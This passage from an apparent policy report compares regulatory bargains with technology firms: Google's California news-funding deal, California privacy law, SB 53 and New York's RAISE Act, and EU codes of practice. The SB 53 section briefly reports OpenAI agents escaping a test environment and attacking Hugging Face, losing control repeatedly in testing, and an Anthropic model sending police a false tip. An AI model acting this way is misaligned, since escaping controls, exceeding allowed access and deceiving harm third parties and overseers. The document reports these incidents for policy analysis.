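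According to the same investigation, Google was willing to walk away unless taxpayers contributed too. Newsom's office had told Wicks for about a year that there would be no state money, but it eventually agreed to $70 million. People familiar with the talks said Google wanted a precedent to use in other states, and one of them said Google expected the cost to taxpayers to discourage those states from following California. Publicly, Google said that a healthy news industry needs support from both government and a broad range of companies.

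The negotiations had begun with bills to charge Google and ended with the state promising more new money for newsrooms than Google did.

### The parts of the $250 million

Nieman Lab's *Newsonomics* (2024), a column by the news analyst and publisher Ken Doctor, gives the clearest breakdown of the announced total of $242.5 million over five years.

| Part | Five-year value |
|---|---|
| New Google money for a newsroom fund | $55 million |
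| State money for the same fund | $70 million |
| Google's existing grants and payments to California newsrooms | $55 million |
| AI accelerator, paid for by technology companies | $62.5 million |

Only the $125 million in the newsroom fund was new money for journalism, and the state was to supply 56 percent of it. Google's promise to continue its existing grants had some value, since the company had threatened to cut its funding for newsrooms, but the grants gave publishers nothing new.

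The new money averaged $25 million a year, a twentieth of what SB 1327 was expected to provide for newsrooms. AB 886 is harder to compare because it named no sum. Google's $11 million a year was about 15 percent of what it pays in Canada, which has roughly as many people as California. Columbia media scholar Anya Schiffrin estimated that Google owes California publishers $1.4 billion a year, according to ABC News, but that is an estimate of what news is worth to Google, and the bill might have raised far less.

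These comparisons leave out the chance that the bills would have failed. If a bill expected to provide $500 million a year had a 5 percent chance of surviving the governor and the courts, its expected value was $25 million a year, the same as the deal's. The deal was therefore a reasonable trade only if the bills were very unlikely to survive and the promised money came.

### Promised and paid

The payments were to be largest in the first year, with $30 million from the state and $15 million from Google. Each would then pay $10 million a year for four years. The planned first-year total fell short of the $100 million goal set by Wicks's office. The Los Angeles Times listed only about $60 million, including Google's existing grants and a first payment toward the accelerator.

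The August announcement named the journalism school at the University of California, Berkeley, as the fund's administrator, but the school had never accepted the role. In October it wrote to Wicks to decline, partly because a separate board would decide which newsrooms got money, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. The program went to the State Library in May 2025 and then to the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz).

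Newsom included the full $30 million in his January 2025 budget proposal. In May, facing a $12 billion deficit, he cut it to $10 million. A week later Google reduced its first payment from $15 million to $10 million. Google had agreed only to match state money, according to *Google follows Newsom in reducing support for California local news*, a CalMatters article published by LAist.

In January 2026 Newsom proposed a budget with no money for the program's second year. By then no newsroom had received money from the fund. Chuck Champion, who runs the publishers' association, accused the governor of breaking his promise. The state's finance director said there was "no going back on the deal," since California had paid its $10 million. Wicks said she would fight for more. The final budget that summer provided $20 million for two more years, and Google agreed to match it, according to the Governor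 of California's *Governor Newsom announces $20 million in grant funding matched by Google* (2026).

On November 23, 2026, the program announced its first grants, worth $18.75 million, to 214 news organizations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms* (2026). The average grant is about $88,000. More than 60 percent of the recipients have fewer than ten staff. The program will publish the individual amounts once the newsrooms have signed grant agreements.

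| | Promised in August 2024 | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State, first year | $30 million | $10 million |
| Google, first year | $15 million | $10 million |
| State, second and third years | $20 million | $20 million in the 2026 budget |
| Google, second and third years | $20 million | Google has agreed to match the state |
| State and Google, fourth and fifth years | $40 million | No state money allocated, so nothing to match |
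| AI accelerator | $62.5 million | Not set up as of January 2026 |
| Grants to newsrooms from the fund | $125 million over five years | $18.75 million awarded |

If both sides keep to the original schedule from now on, the fund will receive $100 million, or 80 percent of what they promised. The $25 million shortfall all comes from the first year, and $20 million of it is the state's. The last two years are less secure. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and nothing requires his successor to honor the agreement, according to a Politico investigation excerpted in Slashdot's *Google's $250M Deal with California to Fund Newsrooms May Be Stalled*.

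Publishers also lost the funding formula that many had expected. The 2024 plan would have divided the fund according to how many journalists each outlet employed, with 12 percent reserved for small outlets in underserved markets. The program instead offered one-time competitive grants of $20,000 to $250,000. The change seems to have helped small newsrooms, but publishers can no longer calculate in advance what they will receive.

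### The accelerator

The AI accelerator was the vaguest part of the deal. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks said a private nonprofit would help run it and it would fund organizations in many fields, including journalism and the environment, to experiment with AI. Wicks valued it at $62.5 million, ABC News reported $70 million, and a draft of the agreement that Bloomberg saw listed $12.5 million for AI research. The draft's figure could be one year's share of Wicks's, which works out to $12.5 million a year over five years. Google would not give an amount.

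OpenAI was supposed to contribute technical services, and the deal's supporters expected other technology companies to join. Poynter (2026), a nonprofit that trains journalists, reported in January that nobody had set up the accelerator and that neither OpenAI nor any other technology company had joined the program. *California Lawmakers Establish $20M Google Grant Partnership*, by Rebuild Local News, which campaigns for public support of journalism, likewise found that the accelerator did not seem "to have come to fruition." Neither the announcement that accompanied Google's smaller payment in May 2025 nor the governor's announcement of new money in July 2026 mentioned it.

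A quarter of the announced total therefore seems to have disappeared with little protest. The journalists' unions had opposed the accelerator from the start because they feared AI tools would replace reporters. Publishers would have preferred the money for newsrooms, so nobody who had bargained for the deal had much reason to insist on the accelerator.

### How one side's cut released the other

The matching clause made Google's payment conditional on the state's, which depended on an annual budget vote. When Newsom cut $20 million from the state's payment, the clause allowed Google to cut its own, and newsrooms lost $25 million in all.

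The original plan had Google paying half as much as the state in the first year, which would have meant $5 million after Newsom's cut. Google instead matched the state's $10 million, paying $5 million less than first planned without breaking its word. It could still have paid the full $15 million, but it offered to pay more only if the state, companies or philanthropists also gave more, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Asm. Wicks Announces Partnership with State Library* (2025).

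Erin Ivie, a spokesperson for Wicks, told CalMatters that Google's Canadian deal was also contingent on state funding. The comparison is doubtful, because Google owes the Canadian sum regardless of how much the Canadian government spends on journalism.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 155* (2025), which Newsom signed in October 2025, put the program into law and forbids the state to spend more from the fund in any year than private donors do. If Google, in turn, only matches the state's contribution, the program can spend at most twice the smaller contribution. For example, if Google is willing to pay $10 million and the state offers $4 million, newsrooms get $8 million and Google keeps the other $6 million. If Google pays nothing and no other donor replaces it, the state cannot spend anything.

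The new rule protects taxpayers from funding the program alone, but Rebuild Local News warned that it puts the program's survival "almost fully in Google's hands." The statute does not require Google to pay. GO-Biz controls how the state's money is spent, while Google chose the administrator for its share, according to GO-Biz's *California Civic Media Program*.

Matching can also encourage the state to pay. Because Google matches the state's money, newsrooms lose two dollars for every dollar legislators cut, which gives the program's supporters a good argument at budget time. That may have helped in the summer of 2026, when legislators restored money that Newsom had left out and Google matched it. But if legislators lose interest in the program, the argument no longer works, and Google can stop paying without breaking a promise.

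The case is a poor test of whether Google would have paid less once the bills were shelved, because the state fell short before Google had to decide. If Google's obligation had been fixed, the case would have shown how reliable its promise was.

### The argument over the deal

Wicks told Bloomberg that the deal was "the floor, not the ceiling" and the best one politically possible. The publishers' association, which had sponsored AB 886, accepted it. Its board chair, Julie Makinen, said the deal was "not what we had hoped for" but would provide some help. Chase asked why anyone would turn down money that could help pay reporters the following year.

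Doctor made the fullest case for the deal, arguing that it avoided the news block that had hurt Canadian publishers, left Google's other grants in place, and offered perhaps $5,000 to $10,000 per journalist, which he called helpful but "not game-changing." He also expected the money to flow fairly soon, noting that Canada's law had not yet produced any payments. But Canadian newsrooms received their first money in 2025, while California did not announce its first grants until November 2026.

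Many people who had supported the bills opposed the deal. The Media Guild of the West, which represents journalists in Southern California, wanted Google to pay more than it pays in Canada and wanted recipients of the money to have current union contracts. The deal met neither demand. Matt Pearce, then the union's president, called it a "total rout" of the state's attempt to check Google's power. KQED's *Journalists' Union* reported that in January 2025 the union asked the state to renegotiate. Glazer objected that the deal left out companies such as Meta and undercut work on a long-term solution.

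Glazer's point about the long term has held up better than the hope that the deal would set a minimum. The deal provided less than that minimum in its first year, and SB 1327, which Google could not have escaped by dropping news, died along with AB 886. The strongest argument for the deal is that a veto was likely and would have left newsrooms with nothing new in 2024.

Doctor wrote that the key players had made it clear in 2023 that they expected a settlement rather than a law, which makes it harder to tell whether lawmakers ever meant to pass AB 886. If Doctor is right, Wicks may have introduced the bill in earnest and also seen it as a way to get Google to negotiate. But a bill that everyone expects to end in a settlement gives the company little reason to offer much.

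Several of the people who judged the deal also had a financial interest in it. Google has funded LION and Doctor's own news site. CalMatters belongs to the publishers' association, and its chief executive supported the deal as a LION board member, which CalMatters disclosed in its coverage. Pearce later became policy director at Rebuild Local News, which criticized the program and sponsored the tax credits that California adopted in 2026.

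### The Community NEWS Act

On September 30, 2026, Newsom signed AB 2222, the Community NEWS Act, which Assemblymember Christopher Ward wrote with Wicks. The act creates refundable tax credits for news organizations for tax years 2027 to 2031 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs bill strengthening local journalism*, 2026). "Refundable" means that an outlet whose credit exceeds its tax bill receives the difference in cash, so a nonprofit that owes no tax can benefit.

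The credit is worth $20,000 a year for each of an outlet's first five full-time journalists and $15,000 for each one after that. The outlet gets another $15,000 for each new full-time position and $7,500 for each part-time journalist. A newsroom with ten full-time journalists would receive $175,000 a year, about twice the average one-time grant from the Google program. Rebuild Local News' *California's Community NEWS Act (AB 2222)* (2026) projects a total of more than $200 million over five years, or about $40 million a year, compared with the $20 million the state and Google now pay together.

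The law includes the newsroom credits from Glazer's bill but not the tax on platforms. California pays for the credits by ending a corporate tax deduction for executive pay above $1 million. The state's tax agency estimates that over three years this change will raise $152 million and the credits will cost $104 million. Google may pay a little more tax as a result, but so may any company with highly paid executives, whether or not it links to news.

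Ending a deduction also raises taxes, which Newsom had refused to do in 2024. But the new law's cost falls on a much wider group, and the change brings California into line with federal law, so no single company had as much reason to fight it as Google had to fight SB 1327. The publishers and unions that had split over the Google deal were among the more than 150 organizations that supported the credits. *California invests in local news* (Peck, 2026) reports that Newsom still wants changes so that the law does not subsidize hedge funds. Hedge funds own some newspaper chains, and Doctor had raised the same concern about the 2024 deal.

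An outlet that meets the act's conditions can claim the credit without winning a competition or waiting for Google to contribute. But the first credits cover jobs held in 2027, and most outlets will probably not receive them until 2028.

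## Privacy and AI bargains that were written into law

When California shelved its news bills in 2024, Google avoided a new law. Other firms have had to accept a mild law in place of a harsher one. In 2018 technology companies accepted a California privacy act because voters were about to decide on a stricter version. In 2025 AI developers got a safety law much weaker than the bill they had fought a year earlier.

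### A privacy law in one week

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for the privacy campaign and ran it with two friends, Mary Stone Ross and Rick Arney. They wrote an initiative, a proposed law that goes straight to California's voters if its sponsors collect enough signatures. It would have let people find out what personal data a company had collected about them and stop the company from selling it. Anyone could have sued a company for at least $1,000 per violation.

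By June 2018 the campaign had collected the signatures it needed. Sponsors may withdraw an initiative until the state certifies it for the ballot, and the California Secretary of State (2018) gave the deadline as June 28. Mactaggart promised to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed a substitute and Governor Jerry Brown signed it by that day.

Lawmakers introduced the substitute, AB 375, on June 21, according to the law firm Hunton (2018). California requires a bill's text to be public for 72 hours before the final vote, so any change in the last three days would have missed the deadline. Toni Atkins, who led the state Senate, said lawmakers were "between the biggest rock and the smallest hard space," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles* (2018). Another legislator called it a "Hobbesian" choice, presumably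 meaning Hobson's, according to McMeley and Mushahwar's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2018). The bill passed the Assembly 69–0 and the Senate 36–0, according to Capitol Weekly. Brown signed it less than two hours after it cleared the Assembly, and Mactaggart withdrew the initiative.

The California Consumer Privacy Act kept the initiative's main rights and added others, such as the right to ask a company to delete one's data. Companies gained on enforcement because consumers could sue only over certain data breaches, for $100 to $750 each, and the attorney general would enforce everything else. A law firm's commentary on JD Supra (2018) called the outcome a win for both industry and consumers, and described the initiative as "well-intentioned but deeply flawed."

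### Why a ballot measure is a stronger threat

Opponents can stop an ordinary bill in committee, in a vote of either house, or by persuading the governor to veto it. Buffy Wicks gave up her news bill, AB 886, in part because she expected a veto. An initiative needs only a majority of the people who vote on it, and the governor cannot veto it. Firms can still spend heavily on advertising against an initiative, so *p* in the payment formula is not always high, but they cannot lower *p* by winning over a committee chair.

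A law passed by initiative is also harder to undo. Under California's constitution, legislators cannot amend or repeal a statute that voters passed unless the voters approve the change or the statute itself permits it. Mactaggart's initiative permitted amendments, but only by a 70 percent vote in each house. The same text is worse for firms when voters pass it, because a simple majority can amend an ordinary statute and firms can hope to weaken it over time through lobbying. Legislators also had reason to prefer a bill, since they would have had difficulty correcting any mistakes in the initiative.

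In the earlier example, the firm that could not leave cheaply would pay at most 65 to avoid the law. It might still accept a substitute statute that costs 70 at first if it expects later amendments to reduce the cost to 50.

Mactaggart also got the order of events right. He withdrew his initiative only after Brown had signed the law, whereas California's publishers had to trust Google and the state to pay after lawmakers had dropped the bills. But he lost his leverage once the initiative was off the ballot. He would need new signatures, another campaign and another election to threaten the legislature again, and the first attempt had already cost about $3 million.

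### Amendments and Proposition 24

The first amendments came within about two months, in 2018, and delayed enforcement until as late as July 2020. *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, described the amendments as technical but predicted that a very long list would follow. The sponsors had known to expect changes when they chose a statute over a public vote.

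In 2019 business groups backed a larger set of bills. Lawmakers exempted most data about employees and job applicants for a year, but a bill to narrow the definition of personal information failed. So did a bill from the other side that would have let consumers sue over any violation. The Act survived largely intact, but Mactaggart could not count on that every year.

He went back to the ballot in 2020 with Proposition 24. This time he did not trade it for a bill, and about 56 percent of voters approved it. The measure created a privacy agency with its own budget, ended companies' automatic 30 days to fix a violation before the attorney general could act, and gave people more control over sensitive data. Legislators may amend it by simple majority, but only in ways that are consistent with and further its purpose of protecting privacy. A company that wants a weaker law therefore has to win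 a lawsuit over that wording or go back to the voters.

Ross, who had helped write the 2018 initiative, opposed Proposition 24, as did the American Civil Liberties Union in California. They objected that it still let companies charge people more for refusing to have their data sold. Because voters had passed the measure, its flaws became harder to repair.

California's rules require companies to treat a browser's opt-out signal as a legal request, which the advertisers' promises did not achieve. Privacy groups had hoped Do Not Track would work in much the same way. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the attorney general's claims that, among other things, it had ignored such signals. In 2025 the legislature also required browsers to offer the setting, an amendment that Proposition 24 allows because it adds protection.

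### OpenAI's ballot measure

In 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, co-sponsored a bill to restrict the chatbots that children can use. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media then prepared a ballot initiative, and OpenAI prepared a rival one.

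CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's ballot measure largely restated existing law, while the competing measure contained new bans. Under the terms of each, if voters approved both, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. A company with enough money for advertising could therefore have used a mild measure to defeat a strict one.

On January 9, 2026, the two sponsors merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the act would require companies to use technology to identify children, bar chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with them, ban advertising aimed at them and give parents more control. CalMatters described it as an amendment to the state constitution, which would have made it even harder for legislators to change.

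OpenAI dropped the measure about five weeks later. Fairplay (2026) and another advocacy group, Encode AI, welcomed the decision in a joint statement on February 12 and promised to oppose any bill that copied the measure. In March a coalition sent a letter still urging OpenAI to withdraw it fully. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter, argued that the measure would have locked in narrow protections and limited families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations of teenagers. The rule that stops legislators from weakening a voter-approved law can also stop them from strengthening it, which makes a ballot measure attractive to a company that expects stricter laws later.

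### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's AI safety law began with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that both houses passed in August 2024. It covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, if they cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, another leading developer, won several changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

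Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said it applied strict standards based on a model's size without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He also asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative. Their report, published in June 2025, proposed letting developers design their own safeguards while giving the state ways to check them. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the report, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes. Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after the veto.

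The table compares the two bills. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) describes the terms of SB 53 in more detail.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similar harms, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them | Large developers must follow the safety framework they publish |
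| Testing | Tests before release, and a yearly independent audit from 2026 | The framework must describe how the developer assesses risk, but the law prescribes no particular test and no audit |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
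| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |

For a model trained with $100 million of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The largest firms had already voluntarily taken on the main duty in SB 53. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. The law requires large developers to have such a framework, and the attorney general can sue a developer that violates its own. A company can no longer just drop its promises, as the advertising networks did in 2001, but it can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

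Complying with SB 53 therefore added little to what the firms were already doing, which made the law easy to accept, and Anthropic endorsed it. Developers were also under less pressure than in the privacy case, because Newsom had already shown that he would veto a tougher bill, and no initiative was waiting if he did. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied them. In a second article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell found that late changes also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify.

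### New York starts from California's text

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that it resembled SB 1047 but did not require a way to shut models down. Governor Kathy Hochul then offered to sign it if lawmakers replaced nearly all of it with the wording of SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a stalemate in which she treated this as her best offer, before the sponsors negotiated some of their terms back into the bill.

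| | Bill passed in June 2025 | SB 53, Hochul's starting point | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban | No ban |
| Test for covering a large developer | Spending on computing | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
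| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $1 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Ownership disclosure and fee to fund the regulator | No | No | Yes |

The switch from spending to revenue matters most for companies that train powerful models on investors' money before they sell much. The sponsors also wanted to reach developers with lower revenue in countries such as China.

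Sources disagree on whether Hochul removed a requirement for yearly independent audits. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law dropped it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* says lawmakers had already taken it out before the bill passed. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* fits MultiState's account better, since it lists yearly safety reviews by the developers themselves among the original duties.

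The sponsors gained a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which has no counterpart in California. It can write rules under the Act, including further reporting requirements, so the state can tighten some duties without a new statute. Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the sponsors, said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety."

Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it the next year. If they had not, the stricter version would have remained law. Legislators passed the amendments, Hochul signed them on March 27, 2026, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

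### SB 53 in its first year

In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to give every new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, says OpenAI then released three models without assigning any tiers. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no mention of the tiers in the documents OpenAI published with those models. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to evaluations under an older internal framework, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control.

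Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The dispute also points to a weakness in making companies follow rules they write themselves. Any lawyer advising a developer on its next framework can see that OpenAI would have been safer if it had promised less.

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, according to Politico reporting summarized in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on death, injury or loss of property. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk.

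The next month OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing. Under its narrow proposal, developers would watch for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police.

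California has since moved back toward SB 1047. On September 9 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned of a separate California regime. Neither law requires the yearly audit that SB 1047 would have. Nine days after signing the bills, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up safety plans that revived parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

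The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes standards set by the state instead of the companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of this needs new legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January.

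In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend the original design. They argue that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know which rules will work, so a law that produces evidence is a sensible first step, and they also want California to strengthen it. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the state's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. The July attack supports their argument because it gave lawmakers the evidence they needed to ask for more, but weakens it because that evidence did not come from SB 53.

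The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under older laws. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies, much as the FTC had accused Google of misstating its compliance with an industry code. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and blog posts.

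Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over similar incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not damages. These suits could lead to stricter duties than the legislature imposed, but the plaintiffs first have to persuade a judge that general business law covers an escaped AI agent.

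### Washington tries to override the states

Developers who dislike a state law can also ask the federal government to override it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, about two months before California passed SB 53.

That December, President Trump instead issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened their federal broadband funding. Hochul still signed the RAISE Act days later. An executive order cannot strike down a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress or a court acts. EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

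By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to act. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft applied to laws on AI development, which is the subject of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. By early December Trahan had a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the two other main proposals in Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

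## European codes of practice, before and after a law

SB 53 gave legal force to promises AI developers had already made. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has tried voluntary codes both before and after a law passed. Online platforms wrote a code on disinformation in 2018, when the Commission had said only that it might legislate. The code on general-purpose AI came out in 2025, after the EU passed the AI Act.

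### The platforms write a code

In April 2018 the European Commission called on platforms and advertisers to agree on a code by July, and said it might propose "further actions, including actions of a regulatory nature" if the results were disappointing. The threat was distant because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to pass any law the Commission proposes, which usually takes years. So *p* in the payment formula was low.

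A working group of large platforms and advertising associations wrote the text. A separate Sounding Board of representatives from the media, universities and civil society could only advise. The board found "no clear and meaningful commitments" in the draft, no measurable goals and no means of enforcement, and concluded that the platforms had not delivered a code. The Commission went ahead anyway. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later.

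The signatories promised to cut off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation, label political ads, act against fake accounts, help users judge what they read, and give researchers data. Each company could choose which of the 15 commitments to accept, and Twitter left out two. The Commission had asked for limits on targeting political ads at narrow groups of voters, but the code contains none. Facebook went on offering such targeting, arguing that any limits should cover the whole industry and come from regulators.

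The free speech group ARTICLE 19 had a different objection. In *EU*, its statement on the code, it argued that companies were trying to avoid harsher regulation by following officials' implicit wishes, in a process that left no room for protecting fundamental freedoms. Brito made a similar complaint about agency threats in the United States.

### The first year

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credited the code with some changes. Before the 2019 European elections, the main platforms began labeling political ads in the EU and created searchable public libraries of them. Facebook also disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2019, but the platforms reported such figures for the whole world, so the Commission's staff could not tell what had changed in Europe.

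Other promises went unmet:

- The platforms had agreed to work out a definition of "issue-based advertising," meaning ads about subjects such as health or the economy. Only Facebook did so.
- The signatories had agreed to choose an outside organization to review their annual reports, but they never managed to engage one. The American advertising networks had promised independent audits in 2000, with a similar result.
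- Researchers still got data only when a platform felt like providing it.

The only penalty for breaking the code was expulsion, which required the signatories to act against one of their own. The code also did not bind anyone who hadn't signed. Conspiracy theories about the pandemic spread on TikTok in early 2020, before the platform joined.

A group of European media regulators had suggested that the code might need to be backed by law, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Disinformation*. In December 2020, three months after the staff review, the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act. The Act covers far more than disinformation, so the code's failings were only one reason for it. Still, the Commission had warned that it might regulate if the code's results were disappointing, and it went on to do so. The American FTC, by contrast, had dropped its call for a privacy law.

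### X leaves

The signatories agreed on a much longer code in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. They intended it to become a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, which the EU adopted that October. The Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover.

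X, formerly Twitter, left the code in 2023. It faced no penalty under the code for leaving, but it still had to meet the Act's duties for very large platforms, which took effect that August. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for flaws in its ad library and for obstructing researchers' access to data. The code had covered both subjects, but the Commission was enforcing the Act's own provisions.

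The companies that stayed did not keep all their promises either. *But did they really?*, a study of the reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023, found only partial compliance. Figures were missing, incomplete or unreliable, and some of the companies' claims were doubtful. Nine academics who examined the same reports judged that the answers to 55 percent of the requests for written information were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*.

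### What the signatories dropped

In January 2025 the Commission published the commitments each platform would accept once the code came under the Act. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, compared them with the 2022 commitments in its *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025). The totals in the analysis are larger than the number of measures in the code because they add together the measures each platform accepted.

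| Subject | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Helping researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising on disinformation | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Joint website and task force | 220 | 202 | −8% |
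| **Total** | **855** | **586** | **−31%** |

The overall figure understates the change. The platforms mostly kept their promises to attend meetings and maintain a shared website, which required little of them. Without those and the monitoring commitments, the total fell 44 percent, from 490 to 273.

The Commission endorsed the code on February 13, 2025, and its new status took effect on July 1. Since then, according to the European Commission, independent auditors have had to check each year whether signatories are keeping their commitments, and the code has served as a benchmark for judging whether a platform is reducing risks as the Act requires. Platforms had faced no penalty for breaking their commitments, but a breach could now lead to a bad audit. They withdrew many of those commitments just before the change.

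The timing has other possible explanations. Meta announced that same January that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States, as Donald Trump was returning to office. Google had already said it would stop selling political ads in the EU because of a separate law, so it had less reason to make promises about them. But neither explains the cut in help for researchers, and Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* describes Microsoft and TikTok scaling back their commitments as well.

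Fewer promises might still be worth more if the companies kept them, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. *Accountability in name only*, a 2026 study that surveyed fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that they remained largely peripheral and had little idea how their work influenced the platforms' decisions.

### What signing the AI code does

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared on July 10, 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. It was about two months late (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*).

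The Act is binding, but signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show compliance by following the code, which reduces its paperwork and gives it more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has to prove compliance some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

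In 2018 a platform signed to make a law less likely, but by 2025 the law had passed, and a developer only had to choose the cheapest way to prove that it complied. Suppose that proving compliance on its own would cost a developer 20 and proving it through the code would cost 5. The developer gains by signing only if meeting the code's requirements beyond those of the Act costs less than 15 plus whatever the lighter scrutiny is worth.

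The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider. The chapter on safety and security is for the few companies with the most advanced models, and it asks them to work through a series of steps:

1. Write a framework that explains how the company will assess severe risks and what level of risk it will accept.
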